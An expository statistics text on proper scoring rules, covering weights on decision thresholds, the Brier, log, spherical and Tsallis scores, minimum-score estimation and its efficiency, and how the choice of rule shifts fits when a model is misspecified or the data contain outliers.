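*Pandora's Regret* (2026) scores forecasts by the expected cost of the search they guide. Suppose a machine has failed for one of three reasons, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an engineer checks them one at a time until the cause turns up. If each check costs 1, the best order is from most to least probable, and the expected cost is 1.7. An incorrect forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leads to the same order, so it gets the same score as the correct one. The paper shows how varying the costs of the checks can make the scores differ.

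Now suppose the first check costs 3. The best order ranks causes by probability divided by cost, highest first. The true probabilities therefore put the first cause last, which gives an expected cost of 3.2, while the mistaken forecast puts it second, which gives 3.3. *Pandora's Regret* draws the costs at random and proves that the average score is strictly proper if the ratio of any two costs can fall anywhere between zero and infinity. Any error in the relative probabilities then changes the order for some set of costs.

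The same method can repair an improper scoring rule. Brehmer and Gneiting treat the report as the action and the improper score as the loss. The scorer takes the forecaster's stated belief, finds the report that would minimise the expected penalty under it, and scores that report instead, so the forecaster gains nothing by misstating the belief. For the absolute error, the best report is 0 or 1, and the repaired rule is the zero-one score. For the formula (x − μ)² + σ², which rewards forecasters for claiming no uncertainty, the repaired rule is the squared error (x − μ)². Neither repaired rule is strictly proper, because many beliefs lead to the same best report. For the cubed error, the best report is √q/(√q + √(1 − q)), which is different for every q, so the repaired rule is strictly proper.

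The repair fails if there is no best report. With the normalised squared error (x − μ)²/σ², for example, a forecaster can always lower the penalty by claiming a larger variance, so no report is best unless something caps the variance.

### Weights on decision thresholds

Any choice between two actions that depends on a single event can be made by comparing the event's probability p with a threshold, like the grower's 0.25. Let c be the cost of acting when the event does not happen, and 1 − c the extra cost of not acting when it does, scaled so that the two add up to one. For the grower, needless protection costs 1, and failing to protect against a frost costs 4 − 1 = 3 more than protecting would have, so c = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The expected cost is c(1 − p) for acting and (1 − c)p for not acting, so it is best to act when p is above c.

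By the best-action construction, this decision gives a proper rule. The penalty is 1 − c if the event happens and the forecast was at or below c, c if the event does not happen and the forecast was above c, and zero otherwise. One such rule detects only whether the forecast is on the right side of c. To detect other errors, we can add up the rules for many thresholds, with a weight w(c) ≥ 0 on each:

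S₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, over thresholds from q to 1,

S₀(q) = ∫ c w(c) dc, over thresholds from 0 to q.

The sum is proper because each part is proper. Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that essentially every proper binary rule has this form, generalising earlier results by Savage and by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. A rule of this form is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

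A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, with S₁(q) = (1 − q)² and S₀(q) = q². Some authors use a weight of 1, which halves the score but makes no practical difference. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the first integrand becomes 1/c and the second 1/(1 − c), so the penalties are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log score. For any smooth rule, w(c) = −H″(c), so thresholds have the most weight where the entropy curve bends most sharply.

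The weights also give a concrete meaning to the divergence. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, only people whose thresholds lie between p and q make the wrong decision. Someone with threshold c loses |p − c| on average by doing so. The divergence adds up these losses:

D(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, over thresholds between p and q.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this identity numerically for the log score. It simulated repeated forecasts and measured how far an average of several forecasts fell short of the best possible forecast. The shortfall was 0.0891 bits per round both when calculated from gambling returns, which correspond to log scores, and when calculated as the weighted sum of avoidable costs over all thresholds.

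The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and that choice is not neutral. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) objects that thresholds of 5% and 90% have the same influence on the score, although a particular decision maker may act on only one of them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes averaging over a plausible range of thresholds instead. For example, if nobody would treat a patient at a risk below 5% or withhold treatment at a risk above 20%, the weight can be constant between 0.05 and 0.2 and zero elsewhere. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it does not distinguish a forecast of 0.3 from one of 0.9. This is harmless if every threshold in use falls within that range, but the score does not measure how well the forecasts would serve someone whose threshold falls outside it.

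The weights can also reveal assumptions in other measures. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts that David Hand independently rediscovered the threshold representation and applied it to the AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. For a calibrated classifier, the AUC amounts to averaging the costs of errors over a particular distribution of cost ratios, one that the paper calls undesirable.

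### Matching the weights to the costs of errors

Buja and colleagues argue that when a model is meant to support a particular decision, the weights should be concentrated near that decision's threshold. If the model can represent the true probability at every input, the choice of weights makes little difference with enough data, because the true probabilities minimise the expected score under every strictly proper rule. Simple models often cannot represent them. A model might be able to separate patients above and below a 10% risk with one set of parameters, and those above and below 90% with another, but not do both at once. Minimising a proper score then means accepting more error at one threshold to reduce error at another, and w(c) determines how much errors at each threshold c count.

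The log score puts very large weights on thresholds near 0 and 1, whether or not anyone uses those thresholds. Buja and colleagues warn that trying to do well at both ends can lead to poor classification at both.

One could go to the other extreme and put all the weight on a single threshold. But that rule jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, which makes it a poor guide for fitting a model. People also rarely know the costs of their errors exactly. Buja and colleagues therefore recommend a peak with some width, and they offer a family of weights shaped like the beta distribution:

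w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 0 gives the log score, and α = β = 1 gives the Brier score up to a constant factor. As α and β grow together, the rule approaches the zero-one score. When both are positive, the weights are centred on α/(α + β). If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then c = 0.1, and α = 2 with β = 18 centres the weights on 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.065.

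Buja and colleagues tried this on a diabetes data set with 724 cases, which they split at random into training and test sets 400 times. They fitted a logistic regression with the log score on half of the splits, and the same kind of model with weights centred on 0.9 on the other half. On the test sets, the tailored rule led to clearly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95. The improvement at 0.90 was of borderline statistical significance, and at 0.50 the tailored rule did slightly worse. This pattern is what we would expect from the argument, although it comes from a single data set.

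When the weights have a narrow peak, the rule can barely distinguish some very different forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, consider α = 30 and β = 90, which centres the weights on 0.25. A forecaster who always reports 0.85 then gets practically the same score as one who always reports 0.5. The rule is still strictly proper because every interval of thresholds has some weight, but the weights far from the peak are too small to matter in any realistic sample.

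For extreme forecasts, beta weights penalise overconfidence about success more heavily than overconfidence about failure when α is larger than β. For positive α and β, the penalty for being certain of success and failing, divided by the penalty for being certain of failure and succeeding, is α/β. With α = 1 and β = 3, these penalties are 1/12 and 1/4. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses beta weights to score AI agents' forecasts of whether they will complete a task, gives the opposite direction, describing a small α relative to β as putting more weight on overconfident predictions of success.

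### Rules for more than two outcomes

With several outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of squared errors over all of them:

S(x, Q) = Σ (q(y) − 1[y = x])² = 1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)²,

where 1[y = x] is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. For two outcomes, this is twice the binary version used so far. Dropping the constant 1 gives the quadratic score, −2q(x) + Σ q(y)², which also works for densities if an integral replaces the sum.

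The spherical score divides the probability of the outcome by the length of the forecast vector:

S(x, Q) = −q(x) / √(Σ q(y)²).

Its expected value is −Σ p(x)q(x) / √(Σ q(y)²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is never lower than −√(Σ p(x)²), and it equals that value only if q is proportional to p. Since both sum to one, they must then be equal, so the rule is strictly proper. Geometrically, the expected score depends on the forecast only through the angle between the vectors p and q. The *pseudospherical* scores generalise this rule by replacing the square with another power α > 1:

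S(x, Q) = −q(x)^(α−1) / (Σ q(y)^α)^(1−1/α).

A larger family comes from applying the tangent construction to each outcome separately. Choose a convex function ψ of a single number and let the entropy be H(P) = −Σ ψ(p(x)). The result is the Bregman score,

S(x, Q) = −ψ′(q(x)) − Σ [ψ(q(y)) − q(y)ψ′(q(y))],

with divergence

D(P, Q) = Σ [ψ(p(x)) − ψ(q(x)) − ψ′(q(x))(p(x) − q(x))].

Each term of the divergence is the gap between the convex curve ψ and its tangent, so no term is negative. If ψ is strictly convex, the sum is zero only when Q = P. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Dawid with showing that these rules are the only proper ones that consist of a function of q(x) plus a term that does not depend on the outcome. The spherical score is not one of them because it multiplies q(x) by a normalising term instead of adding one.

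Taking ψ(t) = t ln t gives the log score, and ψ(t) = t² gives the quadratic score. Taking ψ(t) = t^γ with γ > 1 gives the Tsallis score,

S(x, Q) = (γ − 1) Σ q(y)^γ − γ q(x)^(γ−1).

The Tsallis family includes the quadratic score, at γ = 2. If we add 1 to the Tsallis score and then divide the result by γ − 1, it approaches the log score, −ln q(x), as γ approaches 1. For any fixed γ above 1, the penalty for giving zero probability to what happened is at most γ − 1 when the outcomes are discrete, whereas under the log score it is infinite. Statisticians use the family to fit models to data with outliers because of this limit on the penalty.

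The choice of ψ determines how the penalty for an error depends on the probability of the outcome. Consider again three outcomes with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The forecast is wrong by 0.1 about both A and C, but the three rules divide the blame differently:

| Rule | ψ(t) | Cost of the error on A | Cost of the error on C | Share due to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
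| Log | t ln t | 0.009 | 0.039 | 81% |
| Quadratic | t² | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50% |
| Tsallis, γ = 3 | t³ | 0.017 | 0.004 | 19% |

The log score entries differ from those in the earlier table because the Bregman form adds q(x) − p(x) to each term, but these additions sum to zero, so the total is still 0.047. Most of the log score's penalty comes from the less probable outcome, while most of the penalty under the Tsallis score with γ = 3 comes from the more probable one. The choice between γ = 2 and γ = 3 matters only with three or more outcomes. With two, p³ + (1 − p)³ equals 1 − 3p(1 − p), so both values of γ give the Brier score up to scale and a constant.

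The entropy theorem also covers scores for numerical outcomes, including the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), whose entropy depends on the cumulative distribution, and the Hyvärinen score, whose entropy depends on the slope of the log density.

### What a small error costs

To see how a binary rule treats small errors, suppose the true probability is p and the forecast is q = p + d. The divergence is

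D(p, q) = H(q) + H′(q)(p − q) − H(p).

Its slope in q is H″(q)(p − q), which equals w(q)(q − p). If d is small, w hardly changes between p and p + d, and integrating the slope over that range gives

D(p, p + d) ≈ ½ w(p) d².

For the Brier score, w = 2 and the penalty is exactly d². For the log score, the penalty is about d²/(2p(1 − p)). For the spherical score, −H″(p) is (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2), and the penalty is about half of this times d².

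The table also includes a rule that Buja and colleagues derived from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Boosting usually minimises an exponential loss. In terms of probabilities, this loss becomes a proper rule with penalties √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and √(q/(1 − q)) if it does not. A small error adds about d²/(4(p(1 − p))^(3/2)) to the expected penalty. Each entry in the table is the number that multiplies d².

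| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 2.0 | 9.3 | 254 |
| Log | 2.0 | 5.6 | 50.5 |
| Brier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spherical | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

We can multiply any rule by a constant, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful by themselves. The Brier score penalises an error of 0.001 equally at p = 0.01 and p = 0.5. The log score penalises it about 25 times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5, and the spherical score a little over a third as much. The Brier score barely changes between forecasts of 1% and 2%, even when that difference matters to a forecaster of rare events.

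The formula is accurate only if d is small compared with both p and 1 − p. Suppose an event has probability 0.01 and two forecasters report 0.001 and 0.019, so each is off by 0.009. The formula gives both a penalty of 0.0041 under the log score. The exact penalties are 0.0141 for the low forecast and 0.0026 for the high one, so the log score penalises the underestimate more than five times as heavily. The Brier score gives both the same penalty, 0.000081. The asymmetry comes from the log score's weights, which are much larger at thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 than at those between 0.01 and 0.019.

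Buja and colleagues observe that the log score's weight, 1/(p(1 − p)), is the reciprocal of the variance of a binary outcome. A frequency estimated from n observations typically misses the true probability by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting this for d gives a log-score penalty of 1/(2n) for any p. With 100 observations, the penalty is 0.005 nats at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, while the corresponding Brier penalties are 0.0025 and 0.0009. The log score therefore penalises an error relative to the typical sampling error at that probability, whereas the Brier score penalises errors of the same size equally at every probability.

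## How does minimising a score estimate a model?

A statistical model usually leaves some numbers open, such as the mean of a normal distribution or the weights of a neural network. Write θ for these parameters and P_θ for the distribution that the model gives at θ. Given observations x₁, …, x_n and a proper scoring rule S, the minimum score estimator is the parameter value with the lowest total score:

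θ̂ = the value of θ that minimises Σ S(x_i, P_θ).

With the log score, this total is the negative log-likelihood, so θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) works out how θ̂ behaves under other proper rules. Its theory is frequentist, so it treats θ as fixed and describes how the estimate would vary from one sample to the next.

Another way to describe the estimator uses the empirical distribution P̂, which puts probability 1/n on each observation. The total score is

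n S(P̂, P_θ) = n [H(P̂) + D(P̂, P_θ)],

and the entropy H(P̂) does not depend on θ. The fitted model is therefore the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the data. (For continuous data H(P̂) can be infinite, but the total score is still usable.) Many other methods that fit a density by minimising its distance from the data have to smooth the data into a curve first, and someone has to decide how much to smooth. Dawid and colleagues point out that no proper rule needs this step, because the total uses only the scores at the observed values.

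### The gradient averages to zero at the truth

Let s(x, θ) be the gradient of the score, the rate at which S(x, P_θ) changes as θ changes. If θ has several components, s is a vector with one entry for each. At a smooth minimum the total gradient is zero, so θ̂ solves

Σ s(x_i, θ̂) = 0.

Suppose the data come from the model with parameter θ₀. The central result, which Dawid and colleagues credit to Dawid and Lauritzen (2006), in *The geometry of decision theory*, is that for any proper rule

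E[s(X, θ₀)] = 0,

where E is the average over outcomes X drawn from P_θ₀. The proof takes three steps. Propriety means that the expected score S(P_θ₀, P_θ), as a function of θ, is lowest at θ = θ₀. A smooth function has zero slope at a minimum inside its range. If we can exchange the order of averaging and differentiating, the slope of the expected score is the expected gradient, which must therefore be zero.

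For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the gradient of the Brier score at θ = 0.7 is −0.6 for heads and 1.4 for tails, so its average is 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0. The gradient of the log score is −1/0.7 for heads and 1/0.3 for tails, and also averages to zero. The gradient of absolute error, which is improper, averages −0.4.

Statisticians call an equation with this property an unbiased estimating equation. The estimate it gives can still be biased. For example, the maximum likelihood estimate of a normal variance, when the mean is also unknown, is on average 10% too low in samples of ten.

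The smoothness conditions exclude some models. Suppose an outcome x is uniformly distributed between 0 and θ. The log score is ln θ if x is at most θ, and infinite otherwise. The expected score is lowest at the true θ, as propriety requires, but it jumps to infinity just below that value. The gradient at the true θ is 1/θ for every possible outcome, so it can't average to zero.

### One rule for all smooth models

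Minimum score estimators are a type of M-estimator, which minimises a sum of some function over the observations. A statistician who designs that function by hand has to check, for each new model, that it leads to the right parameter. Any proper scoring rule leads to the right parameter in every smooth model, so the check is unnecessary.

The Tsallis score shows what the rule does for us. Let a = γ − 1, and let u(x, θ) be the gradient of the log density, ln p_θ(x). Setting the total gradient of the Tsallis score to zero gives

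(1/n) Σ p_θ(x_i)^a u(x_i, θ) = E_θ[p_θ(X)^a u(X, θ)],

where E_θ averages over outcomes from P_θ. At a = 0 the right-hand side is zero, and this is the equation for maximum likelihood. For larger a, the left-hand side gives less weight to observations where the density is low. The right-hand side is the value that the weighted average would have in a very large sample from P_θ, and it corrects for the weighting.

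Someone who added the weights by hand might leave out that correction. Suppose the data are normal with a known mean of 0 and a true variance of 1, and a = 0.25. The weights give less influence to observations far from the mean, so without the correction the estimated variance converges to 0.75 as the sample grows. The correction makes it converge to the true value of 1.

The estimated distribution is also the same however we parameterise the model, because the score depends on θ only through P_θ. For example, the estimated variance is the square of the estimated standard deviation. We can also start from a decision problem instead of a scoring formula. Dawid (2006), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, derives an unbiased estimating equation this way, using the same construction that scores a forecast by the loss from the action that is best under that forecast.

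Recovering the distribution is not always enough to recover the parameters. If two values of θ give the same distribution, as when we swap two hidden units of a neural network along with their connections, every scoring rule gives them the same score.

### How much the estimate varies

For a single parameter, the spread of θ̂ follows from a straight-line approximation. In a large sample θ̂ is close to θ₀, so

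0 = Σ s(x_i, θ̂) ≈ Σ s(x_i, θ₀) + (θ̂ − θ₀) Σ s′(x_i, θ₀),

where s′ is the derivative of s with respect to θ. Rearranging gives

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −(average of s) / (average of s′).

Define two quantities at the true parameter:

J = E[s(X, θ₀)²] and K = E[s′(X, θ₀)].

J measures how much the gradient varies between observations. K measures how quickly its average moves away from zero as θ moves away from the truth. The average of s has mean zero, by the theorem, and variance J/n. The average of s′ approaches K. The variance of θ̂ is therefore approximately

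J / (nK²),

and its distribution is approximately normal. A rule gives precise estimates if its gradient has little noise relative to this slope. Multiplying the rule by a constant c multiplies J by c² and K by c, so it leaves the variance unchanged, as it should.

With several parameters, J is the matrix E[s sᵀ], K is the matrix of expected second derivatives of the score, and the variance is (1/n) K⁻¹JK⁻¹. The inverse of K⁻¹JK⁻¹ is KJ⁻¹K, the Godambe information. Mameli, Musio and Dawid (2014), in *Comparisons of Hyvärinen and pairwise estimators*, call J the variability matrix and K the sensitivity matrix. Some papers swap the two letters.

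This argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. In a designed experiment, the researcher may fix the inputs, so each outcome has its own distribution. *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data* (2025) gives conditions under which minimum score estimators still converge to the true parameter. These conditions include a strictly proper scoring rule and a closed, bounded range of parameter values.

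### Why maximum likelihood varies least

The expected gradient is zero whichever parameter value is the true one, so for every θ

Σ p_θ(x) s(x, θ) = 0,

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

Σ p_θ(x) s′(x, θ) + Σ p_θ′(x) s(x, θ) = 0.

The gradient of the log score is s_L = −p_θ′/p_θ, so p_θ′ = −p_θ s_L. Substituting this into the second sum leaves

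K = E[s s_L].

If the rule is the log score, then s = s_L and K = E[s_L²] = J. This common value is the Fisher information, I, so the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate is about I/(nI²) = 1/(nI).

For any other rule, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

K² = (E[s s_L])² ≤ E[s²] E[s_L²] = J I,

and hence J/K² ≥ 1/I. No smooth proper rule can have a lower large-sample variance than the log score if the model is correct and the standard conditions hold. Besides smoothness, these require that the set of possible outcomes does not depend on θ.

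The ratio K²/(JI) is the efficiency of the rule. An efficiency of 0.5 means that estimation with the rule takes twice as many observations as maximum likelihood to reach the same precision. For a single parameter, the efficiency is also the squared correlation between the rule's gradient s and the log score's gradient s_L, so it equals 1 if the two gradients are proportional.

### A coin, then pairs of tosses

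For a coin with an unrestricted probability θ of heads, the gradients of all smooth proper rules are proportional to each other. By the threshold formulas for binary rules, the gradient is

s(x, θ) = w(θ)(θ − x),

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails and w is the rule's weight on thresholds. After k heads in n tosses, the total gradient is w(θ)(nθ − k). A strictly proper rule has some weight in every interval, so the total score falls until θ reaches k/n and rises after it. Seven heads in ten tosses give an estimate of 0.7 under the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and the boosting loss, although these rules penalise errors very differently. For the Brier score J = 4θ(1 − θ) and K = 2, and for the log score both are 1/(θ(1 − θ)). In both cases J/K² is θ(1 − θ).

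The same happens for any finite number of outcomes if the model can assign them any probabilities. The model family then includes the empirical distribution, which has zero divergence from the data, so minimising any strictly proper score gives that distribution as the estimate.

Different proper scoring rules can give different estimates when the model can't reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Even a correct model usually can't, because samples vary by chance. Suppose someone tosses a coin in 100 pairs, and 5 pairs have two heads, 30 have one and 65 have none. If the tosses are independent and θ is the probability of heads, the probabilities of two, one and no heads are θ², 2θ(1 − θ) and (1 − θ)².

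There were 40 heads in 200 tosses, so maximum likelihood estimates θ as 0.200. The quadratic score, applied to the three outcomes, gives 0.191. The data fit the model well, since at θ = 0.2 we would expect counts of 4, 32 and 64. If 0.2 is the true value, J is 6.86 and K is 8.32 for the quadratic score, so J/K² is 0.099 per pair, compared with 0.080 for maximum likelihood, which makes the quadratic score 81% efficient. Scoring each toss separately would avoid this loss of efficiency, since every rule would then return the observed frequency of heads.

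### The mean of a normal distribution

Consider now the mean μ of a normal distribution with known variance σ², estimated with the Tsallis score. The integral in the score does not depend on μ, so up to a constant factor the gradient is

s = −(x − μ) exp(−a(x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Averaging over the normal distribution gives

J = σ²(1 + 2a)^(−3/2) and K = (1 + a)^(−3/2).

The variance is therefore

J/(nK²) = (σ²/n) (1 + a)³/(1 + 2a)^(3/2) = (σ²/n) (1 + a²/(1 + 2a))^(3/2).

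Maximum likelihood uses the sample mean, with variance σ²/n, so the last factor is how many times larger the variance is with the Tsallis score. If σ is also unknown, the factor for the mean stays the same. The matrices in *Robust Tests for the Equality of Two Normal Means* (Basu, Mandal and colleagues, 2014) also let us calculate the factor for the standard deviation.

| a = γ − 1 | Variance factor, mean | Efficiency, mean | Variance factor, standard deviation |
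|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log score) | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 99% | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 94% | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 84% | 1.37 |
| 1 (quadratic score) | 1.54 | 65% | 1.85 |

For small a, the factor for the mean is about 1 + 1.5a², so moving slightly away from the log score loses very little precision. At a = 1, we need 154 observations to estimate the mean as precisely as maximum likelihood does with 100. People accept this loss mainly to protect the estimate against contaminated data.

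The loss of efficiency also depends on the model. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) studies life tests in which the experimenter raises the stress on a product in steps and counts the failures in each interval. In its running example, the efficiencies for the two parameters are 99.6% and 99.8% at a = 0.2, and 91.6% and 95.6% at a = 1. For the normal mean, the efficiency at a = 1 is only 65%.

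### Tests and confidence intervals

A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit at a proposed parameter value with the best fit available. The same statistic exists for any proper rule:

W(θ) = 2 [Σ S(x_i, P_θ) − Σ S(x_i, P_θ̂)].

For the log score with one parameter, W at the true θ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the values of θ with W below 3.84 form a 95% confidence interval. This cut-off can't be right for all proper rules, because multiplying a rule by ten multiplies W by ten without changing the estimate.

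Near its minimum, the total score is approximately a parabola, which gives W ≈ nK(θ̂ − θ)². The variance of θ̂ is J/(nK²), so W behaves like J/K times a chi-squared variable. Dividing W by J/K restores the usual cut-off. For the log score, J/K is 1, so no correction is needed.

Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Under the Brier score, W is 200(0.5 − θ)², and the uncorrected cut-off gives an interval from 0.36 to 0.64. At θ = 0.5, J/K is 2θ(1 − θ) = 0.5. Dividing W by this value gives the usual interval, from 0.40 to 0.60. The uncorrected interval would contain the true value about 99.4% of the time.

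With several parameters, W approaches a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables. The weights are the eigenvalues of JK⁻¹, which measure how far J and K disagree in different directions. Dividing W by the average eigenvalue corrects its mean but leaves its distribution slightly the wrong shape. Dawid and colleagues also give a correction that restores the chi-squared limit, by multiplying W by

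(sᵀJ⁻¹s) / (sᵀK⁻¹s),

where s, J and K are now totals for the whole sample. In large samples W is close to sᵀK⁻¹s, so the product is close to sᵀJ⁻¹s, which has the required distribution.

The ratio statistic avoids two problems with the simpler Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. With several parameters, the Wald confidence region has to be an ellipse, and it changes if we describe the same model with different parameters.

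All these methods need J and K. We can estimate them by averaging squared gradients and second derivatives over the data, or by simulating from the fitted model. Columbu, Mameli and colleagues (2019), in *The Hyvärinen scoring rule in Gaussian linear time series models*, warn that neither matrix is easy to estimate and that J is harder than K.

### What propriety leaves open

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true distribution minimises the expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe strict propriety as the population counterpart of consistency, the property that an estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. Strict propriety does not ensure that the estimate has low variance, that the total score is easy to minimise, or that large-sample formulas are accurate for small samples.

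Minimising a proper score can give a much more variable estimate than maximum likelihood, even when the model is correct. Mameli and colleagues simulated time series in which each value is φ times the previous value plus independent noise, with 200 series of 50 values in each data set. They estimated φ by maximum likelihood and with the Hyvärinen score, a proper rule that uses only derivatives of the log density. At φ = 0.9, both estimates averaged 0.90, but the standard deviation was 0.004 for maximum likelihood and 0.015 for the Hyvärinen score. The Hyvärinen score's efficiency was about 7%, so matching the precision of maximum likelihood would take roughly 14 times as many series. At φ = 0, the two methods were equally precise.

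They also applied the Hyvärinen score to a matrix of sums of squares and products, which keeps all the data's information about φ. Reducing the data this way leaves the maximum likelihood estimate unchanged, but it lowered the Hyvärinen score's efficiency at φ = 0.9 from 7% to 3%. Columbu and colleagues found that the Hyvärinen score does well in some other time-series models, including moving averages, so its poor result here is weak evidence of how it performs elsewhere.

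Minimisation can be difficult even in a model with one parameter. Suppose we observe −1.5 and 1.5 from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean. The total log score is a parabola with its minimum at 0. The total quadratic score has two equal minima, near −1.46 and 1.46, and a local maximum at 0. With two observations, the quadratic score has two minima whenever they are more than two standard deviations apart, which happens about 16% of the time when the model is correct. In large samples from a correct model, the total approaches its expected value, which has a single minimum, but in a small sample an optimiser can stop at a false minimum.

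Small samples also affect the corrected ratio tests. Dawid and colleagues simulated 5,000 normal datasets for each sample size, with unknown mean and standard deviation, and counted how often a nominal 95% confidence region contained the true values.

| Method | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 93.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Tsallis, γ = 1.25, chi-squared correction | 92.5% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
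| Tsallis, γ = 2, chi-squared correction | 87.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| Tsallis, γ = 2, average-eigenvalue correction | 98.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

With γ = 1.25 the corrected regions are about as accurate as those from the likelihood. With γ = 2 they need more data, and at n = 10 the correction that is exact in the limit gives regions that are too small, while the cruder one gives regions that are too large.

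The errors were larger in a harder problem, which was to estimate the correlation between normal variables from 30 observations. Each observation consisted of ten variables, and every pair had a correlation of 0.5. Nominal 95% intervals from the corrected Tsallis ratio contained the true value 93.7% of the time with γ = 1.25, but only 83.0% with γ = 2. The Tsallis Wald intervals were so wide that they contained it in almost every sample, even at a nominal level of 90%, which made them useless.

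## How does the rule change the fit when the model is wrong?

If a model family contains the distribution that produced the data, fitting with any strictly proper rule converges to that distribution as the sample grows. Most families are simplifications that do not contain it, and statisticians call such models misspecified. The best-scoring member of a misspecified family can depend on the rule, no matter how much data is collected.

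### Where the estimate goes

Let P be the true distribution, which may lie outside the family. The estimate minimises the rule's divergence from the data, so as the sample grows it approaches, under the usual regularity conditions, the parameter θ_P of the family member closest to P, as measured by the rule's divergence D(P, P_θ). Dawid and colleagues show that the gradient result for correct models still holds: the average of s(X, θ_P) under P is zero, because θ_P still minimises the divergence.

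If P lies outside the model family, every member differs from P somewhere, and which member fits best depends on how the divergence weights the different errors.

### Two groups and one parameter

Suppose half of all patients belong to group A, where a disease has probability 0.1, and half to group B, where it has probability 0.6. A model forecasts θ for group A and 2θ for group B, so no value of θ is right for both groups. If the true probability in group A were 0.3 instead, every strictly proper rule would give θ = 0.3.

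The Brier divergence is

½(θ − 0.1)² + ½(2θ − 0.6)².

Its slope is zero when (θ − 0.1) + 2(2θ − 0.6) = 0, which gives 5θ = 1.3 and θ = 0.26.

For the log score, the slope is zero when

0.7/θ = 0.9/(1 − θ) + 0.8/(1 − 2θ).

The solution is θ = 0.25, where both sides equal 2.8.

The weights on decision thresholds explain the difference. For any smooth binary rule with weight function w, the condition is

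w(θ)(θ − 0.1) + 2w(2θ)(2θ − 0.6) = 0.

The Brier score weights both groups' errors equally. The log score has a weight of 5.3 at 0.25 and 4 at 0.5, so it weights group A more heavily. The model overstates the risk in that group, so the extra weight lowers θ. The boosting loss weights group A even more heavily, while the spherical score gives more weight to group B.

| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
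| Truth | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Boosting | 0.243 | 0.487 |
| Log | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Brier | 0.260 | 0.520 |
| Spherical | 0.268 | 0.537 |

Each fit has the lower divergence under the rule used to train it. The Brier divergence is 0.01600 for the Brier fit and 0.01625 for the log fit, while the log divergence is 0.0468 for the Brier fit and 0.0463 for the log fit. These differences are tiny, but the choice of fit can still change decisions. A doctor who treats patients when the risk is above 0.51 would correctly treat group B under the Brier fit but not under the log fit. With a threshold of 0.255, the doctor would wrongly treat group A under the Brier fit but not under the log fit.

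The limit also depends on how common each input is. If 90% of patients came from group B, the Brier fit would move to 0.29 and 0.59. If the model were correct, the mix of patients would affect only the precision of the estimate.

### A normal model with outliers

The choice of rule can change the fit much more when the outcome is a number. Suppose 95% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and 5% from one with mean 0 and variance 100. We fit a single normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown standard deviation σ.

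The expected log score is

½ ln(2πσ²) + E[x²]/(2σ²),

which is lowest at σ² = E[x²] = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. The fitted standard deviation is therefore 2.44, although 95% of the data have a standard deviation of 1.

For the Tsallis score with γ = 2, we need the integral of the product of two zero-mean normal densities with variances σ² and τ², which is 1/√(2π(σ² + τ²)). The expected score is then

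1/(2σ√π) − (2/√(2π)) [0.95/√(σ² + 1) + 0.05/√(σ² + 100)].

Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

0.95 (σ²/(σ² + 1))^(3/2) + 0.05 (σ²/(σ² + 100))^(3/2) = 2^(−3/2).

The solution is σ ≈ 1.04, where the second term is about 0.00005, so the outliers contribute almost nothing to the equation. The fit is slightly above 1 because the main group makes up only 95% of the data, which lowers the peak of the density a little. If the outliers' variance were 10,000 instead of 100, the log score would give a standard deviation of 22.4, but the Tsallis fit would barely change.

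### Which answer is wanted?

If the outliers are errors, such as misplaced decimal points, 1.04 is close to the standard deviation we want. If they are real events, such as market crashes, the log score's fit may be more useful. The table compares the two fits with the true mixture.

| | Truth | Log score fit | Tsallis fit, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a value within 1 of zero | 65% | 32% | 67% |
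| Chance of a value more than 5 from zero | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.00014% |

The Tsallis fit describes ordinary observations well but assigns almost no probability to values beyond 5, although one observation in 32 is that extreme. The log score fit gets the extremes roughly right but badly understates how often values are close to zero. If both ordinary and extreme values matter, changing the model would be better, for example to a mixture of two normal distributions.

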